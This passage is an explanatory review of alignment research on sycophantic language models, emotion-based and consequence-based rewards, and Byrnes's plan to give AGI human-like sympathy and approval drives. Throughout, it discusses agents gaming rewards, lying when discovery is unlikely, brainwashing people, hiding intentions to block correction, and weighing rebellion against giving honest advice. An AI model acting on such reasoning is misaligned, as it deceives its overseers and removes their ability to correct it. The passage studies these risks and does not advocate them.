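| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects were smaller in the live chat, where people knew the other person and remembered what happened themselves, but willingness to repair was still about 10% lower. A friendly tone made no significant difference in the first experiment. Neither did labelling the advice as coming from a machine in the second, so such labels seem unlikely to protect people. The sycophantic answers also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which might explain part of the effect.

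These experiments compare flattering advice with critical advice, so they can't show how much of the difference arose because flattery made people more confident and how much because criticism made them less confident. Some participants in the live chat may have been in the right. The researchers measured what people said they were willing to do and did not check whether they later apologised.

People preferred the answers that served them worse, which is the most important result for training. In Cheng and colleagues' first version, participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher, both for imagined conflicts and in the live chat, and they trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A reward model trained on such ratings would give flattering answers higher scores, and optimisation could then amplify that preference.

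The experiments did not test that last step, because the researchers set up each model to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic instead of training it on participants' ratings. A direct test would train two copies of one model, with and without a reward for approval, and compare how often they flatter people. Still, the results and the GPT-4o episode together are good evidence that immediate approval is a poor measure of whether advice helps someone.

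### Reading reward from faces and voices

Instead of asking people for ratings, a machine could watch how they react. Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, proposed this for robots. He argued that robots would need too much experience to learn social skills from scratch, and that they should start with something like the social responses that infants seem to be born with. His Social Reward Function is:

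reward = k₁ × emotion in the face + k₂ × emotion in the voice

Neural networks estimate how strongly a person's face and voice express emotions such as happiness, anger and fear. Each part of the reward is a weighted sum of these estimates, and the designer chooses the weights. Kingsford considered adding a reward for touch but left it for later, since people might touch some robots merely because of their shape.

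To test the function, he collected 437 ten-second clips from YouTube, with search terms such as "crying", "interview" and "senate hearing". People labelled each clip by how desirable it would have been for a robot to cause the scene. The function's scores correlated with these labels at 0.49, and so accounted for about a quarter of the variation. The network for faces identified the right emotion 69% of the time in people it had not seen before, but the networks for voices were right only about a third of the time. The function made its worst errors on neutral scenes with a lot of excitement, which it often classified as anger or fear.

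Pandemic restrictions prevented experiments with robots, so the study did not test what a robot would learn from the reward. The proposal closely resembles Hibbard's 2001 suggestion, and better emotion recognition would not remove the problem Soares identified. For example, a robot that guides a patient through painful but necessary exercises would lose reward whenever she winced, so it would get more reward by skipping the exercises and telling jokes.

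### Rewards from what happens afterwards

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) criticises rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which a person rates an action without seeing its results. It argues that agents should learn from grounded rewards, which are based on an action's consequences. An expert might rate a cake recipe by reading it, whereas a grounded reward would come from someone who had eaten the cake. Other grounded signals include heart rate, exam results, profits, pain and "likes".

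This would address one weakness of ordinary feedback. The woman who missed the birthday dinner may give comforting advice a thumbs-up that evening, then regret a month later that she followed it, when her sister still isn't speaking to her. A reward based on how she was doing after a month would favour the suggestion to call.

Silver and Sutton also propose letting users guide the reward. If someone asks for help with her fitness, a neural network could combine her heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a single number for the agent to increase. A slower process would use her reported satisfaction to adjust how the network combines these signals. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could also notice when it was causing concern or distress and change its behaviour.

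Byrnes objects that an agent could learn to produce signals of human welfare without the welfare itself. If its reward depends on a user's fitness data, a powerful agent might force her to exercise. An agent that loses reward when people show distress could help them or stop them from showing it. Recognising distress does not solve this, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking.

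He illustrates the problem with an agent that earns a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. The agent will probably come to want the button pressed and will take control of the button if it can. But it won't necessarily want to tear open the wall and short-circuit the wire, even if it knows this would produce the same reward. He thinks agents tend to want whatever preceded reward in their experience, which is also why many people refuse an addictive drug even though they know they would enjoy it. An agent may therefore exploit a reward without wanting the reward signal itself.

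Byrnes argues that letting users adjust the reward does not help if all the available rewards are dangerous. He imagines a system that chooses weights for a hundred signals, such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes. The argument depends on the premise that every combination of these signals would lead a powerful agent to do harm. He supports this with examples of how particular signals could go wrong, but doesn't prove it for every combination. A network that could also use everything a person says might represent her wishes better than a list of measurements. But that network would be a kind of reward model, with errors that the agent could exploit.

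As a partial answer, Silver and Sutton's chapter compares correcting an agent's reward to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits them. In their example, signs of human concern would change a paperclip-making agent's reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes agrees that this kind of correction works for today's systems. For example, when a boat in a racing game earned points by going round in circles, its programmers could change the reward. But he expects that a sufficiently good planner would foresee such changes and prevent them, for instance by hiding its intentions. Sutton replied on X, where the two continued the argument.

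Their disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will still be able to correct an agent by the time its reward has gone badly wrong. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that developers may have to solve reward gaming anyway to build extremely capable systems, in which case the danger would shrink as agents improved. Byrnes expects companies to keep fixing the failures they can see, which would make their products work well without showing what an agent would do once it could resist correction. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that such failures will become a serious problem again in future agents because programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language.

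No existing experiment settles this. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI noticed the problem within days and corrected it by restoring the old model. But GPT-4o was not trying to prevent its replacement, so the episode is weak evidence about whether correction would work on an agent that was.

### Admiration under false pretences

A thumbs-up counts the same whether or not the user would withdraw it on learning the truth. Many people care about this difference when they are the ones being praised. Byrnes imagines secretly offering a mathematician the solution to the Riemann hypothesis, so that she could take full credit for it. Some people would accept, but others would get no satisfaction from admiration they knew they hadn't earned. He thinks this is because human social rewards depend on what a person is thinking, including what she knows about how she won the praise.

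An agent with a reward like that might turn down approval that it could get only by misleading someone. Evidence from language models can't show whether it would, because ratings of answers don't depend on what the model knows about how it earned them. Human drives don't guarantee honesty either, as the man who praised his manager's plan shows. Researchers could learn more by training two otherwise identical agents, one on users' immediate ratings and the other on ratings users give after learning everything the agent knew. They could then give both agents the chance to win praise with a lie that nobody would discover.

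## The argument for giving artificial agents human-like social rewards

A thumbs-up rewards an agent for what it did, whatever it was thinking at the time. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers giving a future AI system a different kind of reward, modelled on the Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward that he thinks people are born with. His case depends on five premises:

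1. Innate social rewards are part of the reason people are sometimes kind.
2. Researchers can specify these rewards precisely enough to program them.
3. Programmers can attach them to concepts that an agent has learned.
4. They would produce decent motives in an agent with a different body, upbringing and speed of thought.
5. Those motives would survive if the agent became far more powerful than people.

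If each premise has a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 17%. The plan might still work if the premise about human kindness were false, but human kindness would no longer be evidence that it would.

### The agent Byrnes has in mind

Byrnes calls the system "brain-like AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a machine that can do any intellectual work people can do. Nobody has built Byrnes's version, which would use model-based reinforcement learning to imagine possible plans and carry out those that seem best. A learned component called the critic would rate the plans, and the reward function would train the critic. Programmers could write whatever they like into the reward function, and Byrnes thinks this choice is by far their best opportunity to make the agent safe.

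Byrnes imagines that a team has worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence and has built an agent that works the same way. The agent is already powerful, pursues reward without any concern for people, and lies when lying benefits it. It needs far less computing power than most people expect, and rival teams are at most a year or two behind. Attempts to stop AI development have failed. The team then asks Byrnes what reward function to write.

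Unlike this agent, today's language models can write a considerate apology without any reward for remorse, because they have read many apologies. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward because they imitate people who do. An agent that learns from reward would have nothing like it unless programmers wrote it into the code. Byrnes takes no position on whether the considerate behaviour of language models will last as they become more powerful, because he doesn't expect them to reach general intelligence. That prediction is disputed, and if it is wrong, his argument has much less bearing on the systems that companies are building now.

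### Do innate rewards make people kind?

Byrnes's evidence that social rewards motivate people comes mostly from everyday life. He thinks someone who saves for three months to buy a car is usually rewarded while she saves, and isn't just accepting something unpleasant for a later benefit, because she feels proud of her plan and tells her friends about it. In his view, people take pride in following social norms for the same reason, and he guesses that about 99% of people want to follow and enforce norms for the norms' own sake. He thinks sociopaths behave differently because their Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward are weak.

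A rival theory holds that people mainly pursue status and deceive themselves about it, since self-deception helps them succeed. Byrnes accepts that prestige is sometimes a very important motive but doubts that it explains as much as the theory's supporters believe. Others might say that culture makes people kind. Byrnes agrees that culture matters but argues that genes also determine much of what adults want. The experiments described earlier support a weaker claim, that other people's gains and approval can be rewarding, but do not show how much of that reward is innate.

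Innate social rewards can also make people cruel. A boy whose friends admire bullying can win their approval by joining in. Byrnes therefore wants a detailed theory of how differences in innate drives lead to different adult characters, and plans to look for clues in personality research. One reader who had explored the idea warned him that little research had linked personality to genes or the brain.

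Byrnes also argues more generally that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AGI must be able to as well, and that if people can't, the outlook is bad whatever engineers do. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how human-like the AGI would have to be. For example, an otherwise ordinary person whom nobody could ever stop might behave quite differently from the rest of us.

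### Writing the rewards as code

Nobody could program these rewards today. Byrnes describes the problem as unsolved, his own circuit is only a sketch, and researchers have no complete model of human emotions to fill in the details. The rewards would also be unusual. He says nearly all reward functions in the reinforcement learning literature depend on an agent's behaviour and its results, whereas Approval Reward depends on what the agent is thinking.

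Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want her to notice, which gives it no reason to follow the rules in a basement she never visits. With Approval Reward, the thought that she would be pleased is itself rewarding, so the robot could earn the reward in the basement too.

He thinks this also explains conflicts like that of Daniel, who enjoyed his rival's failure but wished he didn't. For an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, wanting a goal is good only because it helps the agent reach it. Approval Reward can make a desire itself feel good or bad, depending on what admired people would think if they knew about it. On this account, most of the desires people endorse are ones that would impress their friends and idols.

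Engineers can choose which human motives to copy, and Byrnes would leave out spite. In his circuit, spite comes from a variable that is positive for friends and negative for enemies, so programmers could keep it positive. In the earlier example, Maya got a reward of 0.54 when her rival missed his train. With the variable fixed at 1, her reward would be −0.54.

Byrnes argues that an agent without spite could still oppose bullies, because it would care about their victims and could work out how to protect them. That seems right when a victim loses 6 units of wellbeing and a bully gains 2. But if ten onlookers each gain 1 unit from watching, an agent that adds up everyone's wellbeing will let the bullying continue. It would need another motive to side with the victim, and Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would supply one.

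Leaving out an emotion could also damage the agent's understanding of people. If the agent recognises anger in others with a predictor trained on its own anger, it needs some anger to learn from. Byrnes suggests that it might need a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training, unless programmers find another way to teach it. One reader objected that friendship and enmity grow out of the same processes and that a more capable system would increasingly resist separating them. Byrnes suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus control them, which would make them easier to separate. Even so, an agent with no innate spite might learn hostility, for example towards someone who keeps hurting a person it cares about.

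### Attaching the rewards to what the agent learns

The reward code has to respond when the agent thinks a woman is disappointed in it, but nothing in the agent's network is labeled "disappointed". Byrnes lists three ingredients of a solution.

1. The agent needs concepts that match human emotions, with labels that the reward code can read. Programmers could give it emotions of its own and copy the brain's concept finder, or they could let it watch videos of people until it forms such concepts, then find them in its network and label them. Byrnes leans towards the videos. He doubts that programmers could write the concepts by hand, because most of the work lies in connecting them to sights, sounds and situations.
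2. The agent must use these concepts when it notices or thinks about a person. Existing software can already detect faces and speech, and could trigger a version of the social attention reflex. The agent should probably also find it rewarding to pay attention to people.
3. These thoughts must then trigger the rewards. Videos can give the agent sympathy, but for approval it has to talk with people who react to it, for instance by saying "great!" when it solves a problem. Programmers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval counts, whereas parents cannot choose whom their teenagers admire.

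The labels could easily be wrong. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* raises the question of how programmers would know whether a pattern of activity stands for human flourishing or for someone saying the words "human flourishing" on YouTube. They could test the pattern on silent scenes of happy families and on speeches by miserable people, but they couldn't test it on every situation the agent might later encounter.

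Even with correct labels, programmers face what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose people label the agent's actions as honest or dishonest, and these labels train its immediate reactions so that it comes to like honest plans and dislike dishonest ones. The programmers must then decide whether to ever stop this training.

If the agent keeps learning from labels, it will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what people meant by them. For example, an agent whose reaction to faking evidence is −1 might discover a kind of fake that fools the labellers nine times out of ten. They give it 1 when they are fooled and −1 when they notice, so the average label is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, its average reaction to faking becomes positive after eight labels and reaches 0.58 after twenty. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025),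 an earlier essay by Byrnes, describes the general problem that learning tends to fit an agent's motives to the reward function too well, until the agent exploits every error in that function, for example by kidnapping people to force them to give good feedback.

If the training stops, the agent keeps learning about the world while its reactions stay the same. For example, its dislike of lying may be attached to the concept of saying something it doesn't believe. Years later, it may run as thousands of copies that know different things, and no longer think in terms of what "it" believes. It will then rarely use the old concept when it plans, so the dislike will have little effect.

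Byrnes finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable, but points out that human societies face the same dilemma. If he has to choose, he would mostly continue the training, as happens with people. He would also have the agent advise people before anyone introduces radically new technology, which would postpone some of the situations where the labels fail. He admits that hard thinking about philosophy could transform the agent's concepts without any new technology. He also expects the agent to use foresight to protect its existing values, but this helps only if the labels have given it good values before they start to fail.

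### A different body and upbringing

Human social rewards normally act on someone who grows up slowly, in a human body, among people who can restrain her. Byrnes warns that an AGI would not develop under these conditions, so the same rewards might not lead to the same behaviour.

An agent with Sympathy Reward might draw its moral circle in the wrong place. An agent that left people out would be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria, while one that included too much might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Innate detectors reliably make people care about relatives and not bacteria, but many cases fall in between. A man may think of bees as little machines until his friends start worrying about them. People also ignore suffering when thinking about it is unpleasant, and the agent would have the same motive to stop seeing someone as a person.

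Programmers can respond by tuning the agent's detectors. Byrnes is inclined to make the agent care specifically about people and to let it treat animals well as far as people want it to. He adds that people mostly want this when it costs them nothing. That is a large qualification, since treating farm animals well often costs money.

The circle may not have a clear edge, either. A reader pointed out that an agent's concern might fade with geographical or ideological distance. Someone three times as far away would count for a ninth as much if concern falls with the square of distance, and 1/81 as much if it falls with the fourth power.

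### Why sympathy needs a counterweight

An agent that cares about the right individuals could still treat people terribly. Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward alone creates a desire for people to feel as much pleasure as possible, by whatever means. A powerful agent with this desire might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or even replace people with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He expects Approval Reward to counteract this desire, because such an agent would horrify most people.

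The two rewards might compete, for example, in an agent whose total reward is s × a woman's pleasure + 0.5 × her approval, where s is the strength of the agent's sympathy.

| | Her pleasure | Her approval | Reward if s = 1 | Reward if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her to live as she likes | 3 | 5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Keep her on heroin | 10 | −10 | 5 | 15 |

With an s of 1, the agent leaves her alone, and with an s of 2, it drugs her. Byrnes argues that some intermediate strength of sympathy should do some good without overriding everything else, since extremely strong sympathy would lead to forced pleasure and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing. He acknowledges that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting.

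The right setting might also change as the agent became more capable. If it invented a drug that gave her 100 units of pleasure and she disapproved no more than before, it would get 95 from drugging her even with an s of 1. Only an s below about 0.08 would protect her, and sympathy that weak might do little good elsewhere. The agent could also choose a drug that made her approve.

Byrnes therefore relies more on pride than on anyone's actual approval. An agent that took pride in respecting people's wishes would find it unappealing to drug someone, however that person felt about it afterwards. Its pride would apply to what it was doing at the time, whereas this simple form of sympathy applies only to the result.

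### Two routes to pride

For this to work, the agent has to be proud of the right things. Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine. He enjoys their approval, then enjoys imagining it, and eventually being a connoisseur becomes part of his self-image.

In the "desire-first" route, Bob loves drinking wine. Other enthusiasts excite him, so he begins to admire them, and Approval Reward then makes him proud to be the sort of person they would admire. Byrnes has not worked out the details, but he suspects that Bob's thoughts about wine may also affect his thoughts about other people more directly, through some kind of cross-talk.

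The person-first route might teach an agent only to seem honest. Suppose the programmers choose a man named Hugh as the person whose approval matters. He approves a hundred of the agent's answers, of which eighty are honest and twenty only seem so. Seeming honest then predicts his approval better than being honest does, and Byrnes expects it to be easier for an agent to learn. The agent would end up with an ordinary drive for status and would lie to Hugh whenever lying pleased him.

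Byrnes prefers the desire-first route and would start with an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. Almost any capable agent would try to avoid confusion, because knowledge helps it reach its goals. He hopes the delight would also grow into pride in being honest and clear with other people. He believes this is how he became scrupulous about honesty, and he thinks many people who do good work on AI safety have a similar temperament.

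The agent he has in mind is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would read everything, study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people their options, but not act on its own. He would keep some desire for real people's approval in the agent, because it is supposed to inform them and because this desire can support respect for democratic fairness.

One man's introspection and his impression of his colleagues are weak evidence for this route. A poker player may love working out what cards her opponents hold and not want to tell them about her own. Byrnes himself says that someone who knew nothing about people would find the scheme "crazy and convoluted". He also finds this encouraging, because if the human example has revealed a possibility that nobody would otherwise have considered, that possibility may be a special case of something simpler.

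### Honesty without the risk of getting caught

Byrnes long wavered on whether such pride would persist in an agent that gained great power. He presents the arguments as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist argues that a very powerful agent that wanted people's admiration could brainwash them into adoring it. The pessimist also doubts that shame would keep such an agent honest. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. If a woman would gain 1 unit from a lie but lose 100 if anyone found out, she will tell the truth as long as the chance of discovery is above 1%. A very powerful agent might find lies with a one-in-a-million chance of discovery, and then it would have no reason to be honest.

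The optimist replies that people also care about how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes then examines his own motives and finds that he worries about getting caught in lies that the other person would hardly mind, yet is barely bothered when he annoys people by disagreeing with them in public, if he is confident he is right. He concludes that he mainly fears failing by his own standards. An agent that feared only getting caught would wait to misbehave until it had an excellent plan for avoiding detection.

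The pessimist's next argument is that people need real contact with others to stay decent, and that they start to behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former leader, who in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble through thirty years of considerable power. One hand-picked politician is weak evidence, especially as Byrnes concedes that Lee's power was not absolute. Byrnes believes that some forms of pride can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way.

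A reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* described how such pride might fail. This reader had deliberately replaced the imagined person whose approval they wanted with a fictional character. They began to feel proud of selfish acts, and the deaths of people they loved hardly affected them. This is one person's self-report, but an AGI might be able to alter itself far more thoroughly. In the same discussion, Byrnes said he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward would not work on an AGI.

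### Gradual changes in norms

A second threat does not require the agent to lie. An agent that wanted hedonium but also wanted to respect society's norms could change those norms gradually, perhaps without intending to. Even if it refused to make any single change that more than 1% of people would object to, it could, over many years, lead society to accept something that would have horrified everyone at the start.

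Byrnes's optimist answers that an agent with good values would foresee where the changes were leading and dislike it. Human cultures drift because no one is in charge of them, but the optimist expects a single powerful AGI to be able to plan. The pessimist objects that this is inconsistent. Pride was supposed to be safe because it concerns present conduct, but now it is also supposed to control the distant future. The optimist suggests that both could be part of the story the agent tells about its life, in which it is considerate now and helps to bring about a good future. But the two can conflict, and Byrnes doesn't explain how the agent would choose between them. He concludes that gradual erosion is a real risk that depends on the balance of motives, but doesn't mean the plan must fail.

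Approval Reward may also do little to keep an agent's values stable. An ordinary planning agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting this, because it would be less likely to find a cure if it stopped. Byrnes argues that people are more relaxed about changes in their values because their friends often admire such changes as growth. An agent with the same attitude might accept correction more readily, but people could also corrupt it more easily.

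Byrnes sees another dilemma in whether programmers should try to lock in certain values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If they don't, nobody can predict what the agent will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. But locking in a value prevents the agent from improving morally, and the value may stop making sense as the agent's understanding changes. Again, he would mostly avoid locking in values and trust the agent to preserve what matters to it.

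### Byrnes's confidence in the plan

Byrnes calls the truth-seeking agent his current favourite, but adds, "I hate it and expect it to fail". He prefers it because the alternatives he can think of all seem worse. An assistant that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval would have a reason to brainwash them. An assistant that took pride in being helpful might still flatter them, since few people consider it helpful to keep pressing a disagreement.

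An agent that solved by itself the problem of dangerous AI would not need to convince anyone. But Byrnes expects it to escape human control, so any error in its values could determine the whole future. The truth-seeking agent would have to convince people, who might ignore its advice. Byrnes thinks that protecting the world from a rogue AI will probably require drastic and unpopular measures, and he doubts that people would accept these just because a machine recommended them.

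### Do safe motives have to be human-like?

Joe Carlsmith, writing shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, argues that an AI system can have quite strange motives and still be safe. He was replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect strange motives to end in catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts that an AI system could make the future worthless if it shaped all of it according to slightly wrong goals. But he would rather build systems that follow instructions safely, and he thinks the most important motive for such systems is a refusal to take options such as seizing power or resisting shutdown.

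Carlsmith and Byrnes both want motives that apply to actions as well as results, but they differ mainly over where to get them. Carlsmith was somewhat reassured by how well language models behaved in unfamiliar situations, and hoped to use moderately capable systems to help with safety research. Byrnes starts from an agent that doesn't imitate people and already behaves ruthlessly, so he has no such good behaviour to build on. Carlsmith also concedes that strange motives are harder to predict, and calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them in machines smarter than people. Byrnes prefers a human template partly because it is more predictable, since people's experience of each other suggests what might go wrong.

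*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* is more optimistic about making machines care. It proposes that people constantly simulate what others want, and that love or kindness requires only one further step, valuing the outcomes the simulated person prefers. For example, two people carrying a table can agree without speaking on who takes which end because each simulates the other. A machine must also simulate people to follow their instructions well, so ordinary progress in AI might produce most of what kindness requires.

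However, a con man can simulate his victims very well without being kind to them. The missing step is easy to describe, but Byrnes's work on grounding suggests that it is hard to program. One reader of the hypothesis suggested that anyone who thinks kindness is simple should try to write it as code. The essay also acknowledges that people sometimes override a child's wishes for the child's own good, by standards that vary between cultures, and that a machine might come to care about one person or group and impose their preferences on everyone else.

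Some writers argue from child development that safe superhuman systems will need internal motives to stay aligned. Adults begin to correct a child when she is about one year old, and this works because she already wants them to love her. By adulthood, most people keep themselves in line through fear, shame or guilt, and a few simply want to do what is expected of them. On this view, developers correct today's language models from outside without giving them any motive to stay corrected. The argument supports Byrnes's general approach, but shame can also lead people to hide what they have done.

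Others think the values an agent learns matter more than its reward function. A reader of *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* argued that the trained policy, which chooses the agent's actions, can have objectives of its own. Byrnes partly agrees, since he expects an agent to protect its current desires, even by changing its reward function. If so, the order of its early lessons could matter as much as the reward function. Programmers might let the agent win approval honestly at first, then stop training before it discovers flattery. Byrnes doubts this would work because he expects the agent to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest.

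It may also be possible to make an agent safe without copying human motives. A reader of *Reward function design* pointed to a method for modifying an AI system's goal so that the system remains useful but lets people shut it down. According to this reader, the method is extremely different from how human brains work. It assumes that the system judges actions only by their consequences, and it works only if the system actually tries to maximise its reward.

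Another reader suggested making the agent very averse to risk, so that it would accept a small, certain reward instead of gambling on a takeover. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical case in which rebellion has a 50% chance of success, honest advice can prevent a catastrophe only if people follow it, and failure is equally bad for the agent either way. The agent would then prefer rebellion unless its advice had more than a 50% chance of success. The reader answered that people would let a trustworthy agent carry out its own plans, so the chance would be close to 100%. Byrnes objected that an agent that can carry out its plans without anyone checking them can take what it wants without rebelling.
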